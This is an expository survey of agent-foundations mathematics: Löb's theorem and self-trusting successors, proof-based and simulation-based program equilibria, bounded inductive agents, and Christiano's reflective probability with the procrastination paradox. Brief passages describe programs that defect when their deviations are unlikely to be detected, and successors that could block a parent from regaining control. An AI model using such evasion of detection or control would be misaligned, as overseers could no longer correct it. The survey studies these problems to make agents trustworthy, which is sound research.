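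N and R differ by one layer of proof. N can accept a successor that searches for the same kind of proof as N does, because the definition of "good" has exactly one box where the successor's search has one. Payor calls the method brittle for this reason. He would prefer a theory in which such adjustments followed automatically from tracking proof lengths or levels of trust, as in Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, instead of being built in by hand for each problem.

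### Copying in disguise

One commenter suspected that N was only a more elaborate version of the program that accepts exact copies. A circular definition can have many solutions, so Payor's definition of "good" might fit many different properties. A program using one of them would accept its copies but usually reject variants using another. Payor replied that the circularity is harmless because it occurs only inside statements about provability. The commenter then withdrew the objection, having realised that by Löb's theorem all the solutions are provably equivalent.

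The equivalence has a short proof. Suppose "good" and "fine" both satisfy Payor's definition, and let D be "a program is good if and only if it is fine". If PA proves D, then PA proves a program to be good exactly when it proves it to be fine. Every program then has to meet the same conditions under both definitions, so D is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □D → D, and by Löb's theorem it proves D. Two designers who had never met could each construct the property in their own way, and their programs would accept each other. CliqueBots and programs that accept only exact copies cannot do this.

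Slepnev describes a cleverer form of copying in *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*. In each of a fixed number of rounds, an agent has to predict the output of a program and name a successor for the next round. The agent never has enough time to run the program, but it has enough to find a proof in PA of its output. It scores a point for each correct answer. It doesn't have time to answer the later questions in advance, so it seems it must trust its successors' proofs.

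Slepnev's agent A reasons in PA plus the statement that PA is consistent. Before looking at the question, A searches for a program B such that the total score will provably be high if every copy of A hands its work to B. The B it finds answers by searching for a proof in PA, then names A as its successor. A can prove that this B always answers correctly. Running the given program to the end would yield a proof of the right answer, so B could find a proof of a wrong answer only if PA were inconsistent. The next A chooses the same B because A ignores the question when it chooses.

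A therefore uses its stronger theory for only one decision, which is the same in every round, and leaves everything else to a program that needs only PA. Slepnev called this cheating because A has found a roundabout way of copying itself, though he could not say which principle it violates. A would also accept small changes to its code, such as removing an inefficiency that does not affect the choice of B. But it could also delete the code that makes the choice and appoint a B that copies itself directly. One commenter hoped the method would extend to real improvements if a successor used the stronger theory only in ways its predecessor could simulate, but noted that this condition might be a serious limit. Slepnev concluded that the next version of the problem should require agents to improve themselves, not just reproduce, but he didn't know how to state this formally.

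### What the accepting program does not prove

Slepnev's repaired program, Wei Dai's variant and Payor's N all accept themselves, but PA does not prove that any of them is a winner. If any of the three accepted a program that refuses chocolate, PA would have proved a statement that it can also refute, so PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA proved that one of the three is a winner, it would also prove its own consistency.

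Each of them instead accepts its successor after proving a weaker statement. Slepnev's X proves that its successor is no closer to losing than X is, and N proves that its successor will have proofs for whatever it accepts in turn. Neither proves that the successor's line will keep taking the chocolate, so the designers have to draw that conclusion themselves, relying on their own confidence that PA is sound. This is enough for an agent that only needs permission to act, as with Fallenstein's Tκ. The agents also never have to weaken their theory, since every program in the line can use PA.

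The designers' argument works for chocolate because a failure always shows up at some particular program, the one that refuses. It breaks down for the agents in front of the button, whose only goal is that somebody presses it at some time. Slepnev's rule gives no guidance there, because no number of steps is enough to establish that nobody will ever press. Payor does not discuss the button, but his rule seems to bring back the procrastination paradox. Suppose we call an agent good if it presses the button or hands over to an agent that PA proves to be good. Each agent hands over if PA proves that its copy is good, and presses otherwise. PA can prove that such an agent is good:

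1. If it presses, it is good by definition.
2. If it hands over, it has found a proof that its copy is good, and handing over to a provably good agent also makes it good.

So every agent finds the proof and hands over, and nobody presses the button. The agents in the original paradox went wrong because an axiom of self-trust made their theory inconsistent. These agents reason in plain PA, and what they prove is true, because every one of them is good in the sense defined. But being good in this sense no longer guarantees that anybody achieves the goal, and the agents have no rule that makes them check whether it does.

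## Treating another agent as a black box: simulation and track record

An agent can also judge another agent by what it does, without using proofs. Agent A treats B as a *black box* if A's decisions about B depend only on B's outputs for particular inputs. A must then treat two programs alike if they give the same output for every input, even if their code differs. Writers use the phrase loosely, often for any agent that ignores the wording of another's code. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld said that many people find it compelling that cooperation should not depend on wording, but that papers usually leave the idea informal.

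### Three kinds of access

Proof-based agents such as FairBot read another agent's source code and prove things about it. FairBot cooperates with programs in other languages because it looks at what their code does. But it is not strictly a black-box reasoner, since it needs the code and can treat two programs differently even though they always act alike. Suppose a program with an oracle for PA cooperates if PA is consistent and defects otherwise. If PA is consistent, this program always cooperates, just as CooperateBot does. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against the other program, because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot prove that the program cooperates.

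An agent can instead run the other program without analysing it. It needs a working copy, and it can choose the inputs, including situations that never arise in reality. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this works even when the program is a large neural network and it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. They call a program *simulationist* if it uses the other players' programs only by running them, and runs them only against each other or against simulationist programs. The second condition prevents a program from using simulation to learn how an opponent's code is written. Suppose a program W cooperates exactly when its opponent's code contains a certain word. An opponent that copies W's move will cooperate with W only if its own code contains the word, so running it against W would reveal whether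 the word is there.

An agent with the least access sees only what the other agent has done so far. It cannot choose which situations the other faces, and it learns nothing about situations that have not come up.

### Copying a simulated opponent

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an obvious way for a program to use a copy of its opponent is to simulate the opponent playing against it, then make the same move the opponent makes. As LaVictoire and colleagues note, two programs that do this to each other never finish, because each simulation starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this regress with the ε-grounded FairBot, a program that includes a small random element.

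1. With some small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and make the same move.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous move. For the program, the earlier rounds take place only inside the simulations.

Suppose two of these programs meet, both with ε = 0.05. The first cooperates at once with probability 0.05. Otherwise it runs the second, which either cooperates at once or runs the first again, and so on. The chance that this continues for at least *n* nested runs is 0.95ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The innermost program cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so both programs always cooperate in the original game. The expected number of nested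 runs is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19, or 20 with the outermost run included. About one game in 170 needs 100 or more nested runs.

Against DefectBot, the program cooperates 5 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, DefectBot gets 3 points in 5 per cent of games and 1 point in the rest, an average of 1.1. A program that cooperates does better, with 2 points. In general, an opponent that cooperates with probability *q* receives 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q* points on average, so full cooperation is the best reply as long as ε is below 1/2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs that make mutual cooperation more attractive, which allows ε to be as high as 2/3.

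Unlike FairBot, the program is slightly exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with a defector. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the simulations. At ε = 0.01, DefectBot gets cooperation in 1 per cent of games, but two ε-grounded FairBots need 99 nested runs on average. Filan thought this wasteful compared with a proof of cooperation, whose length does not depend on ε. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the number of runs at random without carrying them out. But the compiler would then be analysing the opponent's code, so the program would no longer treat its opponent strictly as a black box.

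The ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot, as Oesterheld shows. Let φ be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves φ, FairBot cooperates, and the ε-grounded program then cooperates too, whether it cooperates at once or copies FairBot. PA can verify this, so it proves □φ → φ and, by Löb's theorem, φ. PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, which the ε-grounded program does only with probability 1 − ε, so PrudentBot needs a small change to accept that probability before the two can cooperate.

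Both FairBots have the fault of cooperating with CooperateBot. In the interview, Oesterheld calls this hard to fix, and he is not sure how serious it is. A programmer who knows about program games might have chosen the opponent at random from CooperateBot, a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that applies the same check to the second program, and so on. A player that meets CooperateBot might then be in a simulation that one of the other programs is running, and it would lose that program's cooperation if it defected.

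### Several opponents and late deviations

Simulation becomes harder with three players, because each program has two others to run. At ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average, so the number of runs tends to grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues show that the chance of halting is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5 per cent.

Their remedy is to give each program a sequence of random numbers as an extra input. The position of the first number below ε is the program's *time step*. At the first time step, the program acts immediately. At a later one, it runs all the players' programs at every earlier step, by giving them the sequence with some of its first numbers removed, and then responds to their moves. The nesting must end because each nested run belongs to an earlier step. For small ε, the expected running time is still infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1.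 If the programs store and reuse their results, the expected time falls to a polynomial in 1/ε.

The outcomes these programs can sustain depend on whether the players share random numbers. If all the players share one random sequence, the programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to. If each player has its own sequence, simulationist programs cannot sustain some of these outcomes. This limit doesn't cover programs that punish others by running forever.

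Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Any two pirates can enforce a fair split by both hiring a lawyer, which leaves everybody with 9. Suppose the first pirate's program uses a random number to defect three times in four, and makes the same move at every step of a given simulation. The other two each simulate it with private random numbers, so each sees a defection three times in four, independently of the other. Each hires a lawyer only after seeing a defection, so both do so only 9 times in 16. The first pirate then averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, it still averages about 10.66.

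In general, every simulationist program is effectively at a random time step, and only programs at later steps can detect its deviations. A program can therefore cooperate at early steps, when others are likely to detect its behavior, and defect at late ones.

### Simulating a successor

In the chocolate problem, a parent can easily use simulation to accept its own copy. Suppose the parent is a program X that takes the chocolate. When shown a program Y, X runs Y and accepts it if Y takes the chocolate and rejects each of a thousand test programs, all of which refuse chocolate. A copy of X passes because it takes the chocolate and rejects each test program after running it and seeing it refuse. X also accepts many programs whose code differs from its own. X doesn't rely on a proof, so Löb's theorem does not prevent it from accepting its copy.

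However, X is a loser. Some Y takes the chocolate and refuses all thousand test programs, but accepts another program that refuses chocolate. X accepts this Y. More tests do not help, since the same argument applies to any finite list. Choosing the tests at random makes them harder to prepare for, but a program that gives one wrong answer in a trillion will still almost always pass. The proof-based programs avoid this problem because they prove a claim about every program that Y accepts, whereas each simulation gives only one answer. X therefore fails the test of no false trust.

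X could avoid generalising from samples by running its successor on every situation the successor will face. That breaks the Vingean principle, and it is also impossible in the cases that matter most. If X can run only a million steps of computation, it cannot finish simulating a successor that takes a billion steps to decide. The successor may also face situations that X cannot foresee, some of them caused by the successor's own earlier actions, so X would have to simulate the successor's surroundings too.

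Simulation has a different difficulty with the button from the procrastination paradox. A parent that simulates its line of successors will eventually see a press if there is one, but if nobody ever presses, the simulation never ends. Oesterheld's random clause suggests a partial remedy, because it supplies the base case that the original agents lacked. If every agent pressed with probability 0.05 before considering whether to hand over, the chance that none of the first hundred pressed would be about 0.6 per cent, and somebody would eventually press with probability 1. But the designers can write such a clause only because they already know which action achieves the goal, so it does not help a parent that wants its successor to discover what to do.

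### Learning from results

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes agents that learn from results which advice to follow. In each round, the agent chooses one of several options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given. The agent considers a set of *hypotheses*, which are rules that specify a recommended option in each round and a promised reward for taking it.

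The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. To *test* a hypothesis, the agent has to take the option it recommends. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum, over all its tests so far, of the reward minus the promise. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
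- *Coverage.* For each hypothesis, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or its record falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis. But an agent that meets both conditions must take good advice.

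Suppose that in every round the agent can do a task itself, for a reward of 0.6, or leave it to a successor. One hypothesis always recommends the successor and promises 0.9. If the successor earns 0.9 each time, the hypothesis's record stays at 0. The agent can then reject it only finitely many times, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.9 or higher. To avoid overestimating, the agent must also earn 0.9 on average, so it must use the successor in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the successor earns only 0.3, each test lowers the record by 0.6, and the agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis. It still earns at least 0.6 on average, because another hypothesis recommends doing the task itself and promises 0.6, which is always the reward it gets by doing so.

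Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids for control of the agent, up to the lesser of the reward it promises and its remaining wealth. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth and their influence. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so it can eventually pay for another test. In one version, the first hypothesis on the list receives 1/*n* in round *n*. This adds up to about 14.4 by the millionth round, enough for a few dozen losing tests of the bad successor.

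These agents can also handle some problems that refer to their own choices. In one example, the first option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always chose the best option and knew all the consequences of its own code would face a contradiction, because it would know which option it was going to choose and see that the other gave a higher reward. The inductive agent gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first.

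Two such agents that repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma can learn to cooperate, but the theory does not guarantee that they will. They could settle close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could secure alone.

The agent must use more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice within the time allowed to hypotheses, it could always recommend a different option and promise more than the agent's estimate. The agent would then keep rejecting it without ever testing it, which breaks the coverage condition. A little extra computing time is enough to prevent this. The agent can still rely on a more powerful successor, as long as "leave it to the successor" is one of its options. The hypothesis that recommends this option takes little time to compute, however long the successor takes to think.

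### What a record leaves open

Trust based on a track record satisfies the Vingean principle, because the agent learns what reward to expect from its successor without predicting what the successor will do. The agent can trust a copy of itself or a program with entirely different code in the same way. As with simulation, it needs no proof that the successor reasons soundly.

Avoiding false trust is much harder. The agent can test a successor only by using it. If a hypothesis keeps promising more reward than the agent expects, the agent must go on testing it forever, even if the hypothesis recommends a disastrous successor. In the theory, a bad test loses the agent at most one round's reward, and another round follows. But a successor that destroys the goal or prevents the agent from taking back control may leave no later rounds in which to use what the agent learned. The theory also considers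 only the current round's reward, so the agent has no reason to avoid a successor that performs well now and causes damage later.

Its guarantees apply to averages in the limit. An agent that chooses badly in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 bad choices in its first million rounds. The share of bad choices approaches zero, but they never stop. The same limitation affects *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online paper that applies these agents to self-modification. It argues that the advantage an agent expects from rewriting itself shrinks to zero on average, under several assumptions about its rewards and beliefs. Even if the argument is right, it does not rule out a harmful rewrite in any particular round.

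A finite record also gives only limited confidence about the next case. After *n* independent tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. In arguing for proof, MIRI called for a risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite, which would take about 300 billion successful tests to show with that confidence. Even then, the tests would help only if they resembled the situations to come, and a successor built to do what its parent cannot is likely to meet situations the parent never tested.

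## Probability assignments that can describe themselves

An agent could also give up certainty about mathematics and act on probabilities. Löb's theorem is about provability, which is all or nothing, so a reasoner that holds mathematical beliefs by degrees might be able to believe in its own reliability without contradicting itself. In 2013 Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a version of this idea with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, which prevents a sufficiently expressive language from defining truth for its own sentences. Christiano's agent can state how probable it finds a sentence to within any positive margin, but not exactly.

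### Probabilities for mathematical sentences

A complete theory contains, for each sentence φ, either φ or its negation. A probability assignment P is *coherent* if there is a way of drawing a consistent complete theory at random such that, for every φ, P(φ) is the chance that the theory contains φ. We also require every theory that can be drawn to contain a fixed consistent theory T, such as PA. Theorems of T then have probability 1, sentences that T refutes have probability 0, and sentences that T leaves open can have probabilities in between.

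Giving every open sentence a probability of 0.5 would not be coherent. One commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, shows this with three statements that set theory without the axiom of choice leaves open:

- The axiom of choice is false.
- The axiom of choice is true and the continuum hypothesis is false.
- Both are true.

Exactly one of the three must hold, so their probabilities have to add up to 1, not 1.5.

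P describes an ideal reasoner. It gives probability 1 to every theorem of T, including those that nobody will ever prove, so it doesn't represent the doubts of a mathematician who has not yet found a proof.

To let the agent reason about its own probabilities, we add a symbol, also written P, to its language. P(φ) is the number that the assignment gives to φ, while P('φ') is an expression in the agent's language meant to refer to that number. The difference is like the one between T ⊢ φ and □φ. Coherence alone does not make the symbol refer to the right number. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* points out that a coherent assignment could have P(φ) = 1 and still give probability 0 to the statement P('φ') = 1.

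### A sentence about its own probability

No coherent assignment can have exact self-knowledge, which rules out the obvious remedy. Exact self-knowledge would require the agent to be certain that P('φ') < 0.3 whenever P(φ) < 0.3, certain that P('φ') ≥ 0.3 whenever P(φ) ≥ 0.3, and likewise for every other fraction. The obstacle is a sentence G, given by Gödel's diagonal construction, that is equivalent to P('G') < 0.3, or roughly "my probability is below 0.3".

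- If P(G) is below 0.3, the agent is certain that P('G') < 0.3. It is therefore certain of G, so P(G) = 1.
- If P(G) is 0.3 or more, the agent is certain that P('G') ≥ 0.3. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0.

Both cases contradict themselves. Christiano and his colleagues replaced exact self-knowledge with a slightly weaker requirement, the reflection principle:

*For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.*

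So if the probability of φ lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does. By the same reasoning as before, P(G) still can't be below or above 0.3, but it can be exactly 0.3. The principle then makes the agent certain that P('G') lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within every narrower interval around 0.3. It doesn't settle whether P('G') is slightly below 0.3, because no interval that contains 0.3 lies wholly on one side of it. The agent gives probability 0.3 to P('G') being slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to it being 0.3 or slightly above. Since G is equivalent to the claim that P('G') is below 0.3, G has probability 0.3, as required.

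The agent's uncertainty about its own probabilities is smaller than any positive fraction. Christiano compares this limitation to how programmers avoid testing whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal. He would prefer exact statements but considers their loss modest.

### Why such an assignment exists

The principle has to hold for every sentence at once, so avoiding the contradiction for G isn't enough. The existence proof shows that some probability assignment stays the same when the agent believes the truth about that assignment.

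G on its own shows how this works. An agent that believes its own probability for G is *p* would give G probability 1 if *p* is below 0.3 and probability 0 if *p* is above 0.3. If *p* is exactly 0.3, the agent knows only that its probability is extremely close to 0.3, so it may give G any probability from 0 to 1. Plotted against *p*, the probabilities it may give G form a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at 0.3 and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where the probability given to G equals *p*, crosses the vertical part at height 0.3. If the agent had exact self-knowledge, the vertical part would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

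The full proof does the same for all sentences together.

1. Let S be the set of all coherent assignments for the extended language that give probability 1 to T. S is not empty, because T is consistent. A weighted average of two members of S is also in S. S is compact too, which means here that every infinite sequence of members has a subsequence that converges to a member.
2. For each P in S, collect all the true statements of the form *a* < P(φ) < *b*, and write them in the agent's language as *a* < P('φ') < *b*. Let f(P) be the set of assignments in S that give probability 1 to every statement in this collection. There is always at least one, because T's own axioms do not mention the new symbol and so allow it to stand for P.
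3. Suppose that a sequence of assignments P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on converges to P, that Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on converges to Q, and that each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ). Then Q is in f(P). For if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then *a* < Pₙ(φ) < *b* for all large *n*. Each of those Qₙ is certain of the corresponding statement, so Q is too.
4. Under these conditions, an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to f(P). This P gives probability 1 to all the collected statements about itself, so it satisfies the reflection principle.

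The third step depends on the strict inequalities. If the principle used "at least *a*" instead of "more than *a*", P(φ) could equal *a* while every Pₙ(φ) was slightly smaller. The Qₙ would then not need to assign the statement probability 1, and neither would Q. Christiano reports that the group tried closed intervals without success.

### Löb's theorem with a margin

Stuart Armstrong asked in 2013 whether a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem holds. He replaced the box with □ₛ, where □ₛφ means that P('φ') ≥ 1 − *s*. The subscript *s* no longer limits the length of a proof; it is the amount of doubt the agent may have about φ. The probabilistic version of the theorem would be that, for any *s* below 1, if the system proves □ₛφ → φ, it proves φ.

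The derivability conditions also need graded versions. Armstrong's versions follow, in the order used earlier for Löb's proof, where *m*, *s* and *t* are arbitrarily small positive numbers.

1. If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □ₛφ.
2. ⊢ □ₛ(φ → ψ) → (□ₜφ → □ₛ₊ₜψ). Doubts about the two premises add up.
3. ⊢ □ₛφ → □ₜ□ₛ₊ₘφ. If φ has probability at least 1 − *s*, the agent is almost certain that φ has at least a very slightly lower probability.

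The extra *m* in the third condition reflects the agent's inexact knowledge of its own probabilities, and it is enough to stop Löb's proof. Suppose that the system proves "if P('Q') ≥ 0.9, then Q". The diagonal construction gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q". Now suppose that P('L') ≥ 0.96. The system can reason like this:

1. The implication from L to "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q" is provable, so it has probability at least 0.999.
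2. Since L has probability at least 0.96, "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q" has probability at least 0.959.
3. By the third condition, "P('L') ≥ 0.95" has probability at least 0.999, because 0.96 leaves some room above 0.95.
4. Combining lines 2 and 3, Q has probability at least 0.958. This is more than 0.9, so Q is true.

The system has proved "if P('L') ≥ 0.96, then Q". To continue as Löb did, it would need a proof of L, which is "if P('L') ≥ 0.95, then Q". Starting from 0.951 or 0.9501 narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because line 3 always requires a starting value above 0.95. If the third condition held with *m* = 0, the system could start from 0.95, prove L, and then prove Q.

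The failure of one proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, so Armstrong also gives a counterexample. Let F be a contradiction. The system proves "not F", so it proves that "not F" has probability above 0.1. If it also proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves that P('F') < 0.9. It therefore proves "if P('F') ≥ 0.9, then F", because the condition is provably false. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would then imply that the system proves F, even though it already proves "not F".

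This argument doesn't work in PA, because PA would have to prove its own consistency. In the probabilistic system, the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 supplies the missing step. So no coherent system can both assign probability 1 to this rule and satisfy the third condition without a margin.

Payor's lemma, by contrast, still holds when probability replaces provability. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* proves a version in which the box means that a sentence has a probability above some fixed level. The lemma doesn't need exact self-knowledge because it doesn't depend on the third derivability condition. A group can therefore reach agreement if each member cooperates when it considers the group likely enough to be trustworthy, where "trustworthy" means that the group will cooperate if its cooperation is probable enough.

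Armstrong concluded that an agent with a suitable P could trust its future copies to within an arbitrarily small margin without having to weaken its theory. However, P would have to be both definable and computable. In his announcement, Yudkowsky did not claim to have removed the Löbian obstacle, and he asked for a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

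### What the agent cannot believe about itself

Under the reflection principle, an agent is certain of the right statement about its own probability for each particular sentence and interval. The principle does not address whether the agent believes the principle itself. A parent considering a child that will use the same P can't list every sentence the child will think about, so it needs to believe that P satisfies the principle for all sentences and all intervals.

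Let R be the statement that P is coherent, gives probability 1 to the theorems of T, and satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence and interval. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, an assignment P that satisfies the principle must give R probability 0. One proof uses a sentence H equivalent to "if R, then P('H') < 1".

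1. Suppose that R is true and P('H') < 1. By the reflection principle contained in R, "P('H') < 1" has probability 1. H follows from this statement, so H has probability 1 too, which is a contradiction.
2. So if R is true, P('H') = 1, and H is false. If R is false, H is trivially true. H is therefore equivalent to "not R".
3. So if R is true, "not R" has probability 1, and P('R') = 0.
4. Suppose now that P(R) is actually positive, say 0.2. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that P('R') > 0.1. It is also certain of line 3, so it is certain that R is false. But then P(R) is 0, not 0.2.

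This ruled out a plan for building up self-trust gradually. If R had a small positive probability, an agent could assume R and revise its other probabilities accordingly, gaining more ability to reason about itself with each repetition. An agent cannot do this with a statement that has probability 0. Some coherent assignments give probability 1 to their own coherence and to the general principle, but they do not satisfy the principle themselves.

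The agent can be certain of something false about itself. Let E be a sentence equivalent to P('E') < 1. If P(E) were below 1, the agent would be certain of this and therefore certain of E, which would make P(E) equal to 1. This is a contradiction, so P(E) is 1, and E is false as a statement about the actual assignment. The agent is certain of E because it believes that its probability for E is below 1 by less than any positive fraction.

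Errors like this seem hard to avoid entirely. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) restates the result that an agent that can form self-referential sentences can't combine factivity (it is certain only of what is true) with necessitation (it is certain of whatever its theory proves). The same two principles made Ahrenbach's logics inconsistent. As E shows, Christiano's assignment violates factivity, but only by a margin smaller than any positive fraction.

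### Computing and defining the assignment

The existence proof does not provide a way to calculate P, and no program could calculate it, because no program that always gives an answer can assign more than 1/2 to every theorem of PA and less than 1/2 to every sentence that PA refutes. Suppose there were such a program, and let D be the sentence "the program gives D at most 1/2". If the program gives D more than 1/2, PA can verify the calculation and refute D, so the program should have given D less than 1/2. If it gives D at most 1/2, PA can verify that and prove D, so the program should have given D more than 1/2. This argument does not use the reflection principle. It relies on the requirement that every theorem have a high probability, so a computable substitute has to let the agent be wrong or undecided about some theorems, at least for a while.

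The theorem also shows only that P, a symbol added to the language, can refer to a suitable assignment. It gives no formula of the original language that defines one. A commenter on the announcement objected that the reflection principle "lacks teeth" without such a definition. The commenter also noticed that the draft stated the theorem only for sentences without P, which made it trivial. Christiano replied that this was a slip, since the proof covers all sentences of the extended language, and he corrected the statement, but the correction did not supply the missing definition.

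Christiano later asked whether a definable assignment could be reflective about the formula that defines it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* takes up this question. Its formula picks out a particular assignment, which gives probability 1 to certain true statements about its own values. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce a series of guesses for each probability that converges to the right value. The program can't in general tell when its guesses are close, so an agent that needs an answer by a deadline has only the latest guess.

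Many assignments can satisfy the reflection principle, and some of them seem to lead to bad decisions. One commenter describes an agent that chooses between two options. Let G now mean "my probability is below 0.1", so that P(G) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always pays 5. Option A is worth 9 on average, but there appears to be a reflective assignment under which the agent is certain to choose B. This assignment gives "the agent chooses A" a probability smaller than every positive fraction, and it makes G more than 50 per cent likely given that the agent chooses A. An agent that ranks its options by these conditional probabilities expects less than 5 from A, so it chooses B, as predicted. Another commenter explains that the principle doesn't have to hold when the agent supposes that it does something it is certain not to do.

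### The button again

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports Fallenstein's 2014 result that the procrastination paradox also affects Christiano's logic. The failure follows directly from the reflection principle. With the agents numbered as before, let φ(*n*) now be "some agent after agent *n* presses the button". Agent *n* hands over to the next agent if it gives φ(*n*) probability 1, and presses the button otherwise.

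1. Suppose that P(φ(*n*)) is below 1 for some *n*.
2. If some agent after agent *n* + 1 presses, then some agent after agent *n* presses. So φ(*n* + 1) is no more probable than φ(*n*), and P(φ(*n* + 1)) is also below 1.
3. By the reflection principle, it is certain that P('φ(*n* + 1)') < 1. By the agents' code, it is then certain that agent *n* + 1 presses.
4. So φ(*n*) is certain, which contradicts the supposition.

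Therefore P(φ(*n*)) = 1 for every *n*. Every agent that consults P finds that a later press is certain, so it hands over, and nobody presses the button. Lowering the threshold for handing over, say to 0.9, does not help, because the same argument shows that the probability of a later press always meets the threshold.

Unlike the theory in the original paradox, P is consistent, but the agents are wrong about an endless future. This is possible because the lottery behind P includes theories that are true only of *nonstandard* number systems, which satisfy the axioms of arithmetic but contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a system, "some agent presses" can be true even though no agent with an ordinary number does. Yudkowsky (2013) wrote up a corresponding theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong for the purely logical case. If each theory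 in an infinite series proves the next one sound, all of them are true only of nonstandard number systems.

Philosophers know a closely related defect as a failure of the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of "some number has property F" to be the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that some number from 0 to *n* has it. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, observes that Christiano's assignment fails this condition as badly as possible. For some property, it gives probability 1 to the claim that some number has the property, but for every *n* it gives probability 0 to the claim that some number from 0 to *n* has it.

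One example is a sentence Z that means "my probability is 0". If P(Z) were positive, the agent would be certain that it was, and so certain that Z is false, which would make P(Z) 0. So P(Z) is 0, and the agent is certain that Z is false and therefore that P('Z') is not 0. Assuming it knows that probabilities are never negative, it is certain that P('Z') is positive, and hence greater than 1/*n* for some *n*. But by the reflection principle, it is also certain of each statement that P('Z') is below a particular positive fraction, such as 1/10 or 1/1,000,000.

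Researchers have considered two ways to repair the logic. One is to make the agent's self-knowledge vaguer by using a fixed margin, such as 0.01, instead of an arbitrarily small one, in the hope that the agent could never become too confident of a later press. In the discussion of the impossibility result for R, one participant recalled that Christiano seemed to have a proof that a general principle of this kind is impossible when the margin is small. Another sketched the difficulty but thought the sketch might not rule out the exact principle proposed.

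Fallenstein suggested changing the goal instead, so that sufficiently late actions have little effect on how well the agent does. Pressing the button in the distant future would then be worth almost nothing, so the agent would have a reason to press it now. The suggestion was for reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about the probable output of programs that can consult the same device. Agents that use them can fail to press the button in the same way. One participant was unsure that people would want such a goal, and asked whether a flourishing civilisation that eventually died out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

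### Whether an agent should be coherent about itself

Christiano's solution keeps the probabilities coherent and makes self-knowledge slightly inexact. Philosophers have debated whether this is the right choice. Their standard example is a sentence π that means "the probability of π is less than 1/2". Probabilism is the view that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, and introspection is the principle that an agent is certain of its own degrees of belief. Campbell-Moore explains that π makes probabilism and introspection incompatible, for the same reason that G does. In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie used this to argue against probabilism.

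Caie also argued that the usual defences of probabilism fail for sentences like π. One defence holds that an incoherent agent could always have had beliefs closer to the truth. We can measure inaccuracy by squaring the distance between each degree of belief and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If an agent believes π to degree 1/2, π is false. If it also believes "not π" to degree 1, its total error is 0.25, all of it from π. These degrees of belief are incoherent because they add up to 1.5. A coherent agent's degrees of belief in π and "not π" must add up to 1, so it is less accurate than the incoherent agent, with a lowest possible error of 0.5 when it believes each to degree 1/2.

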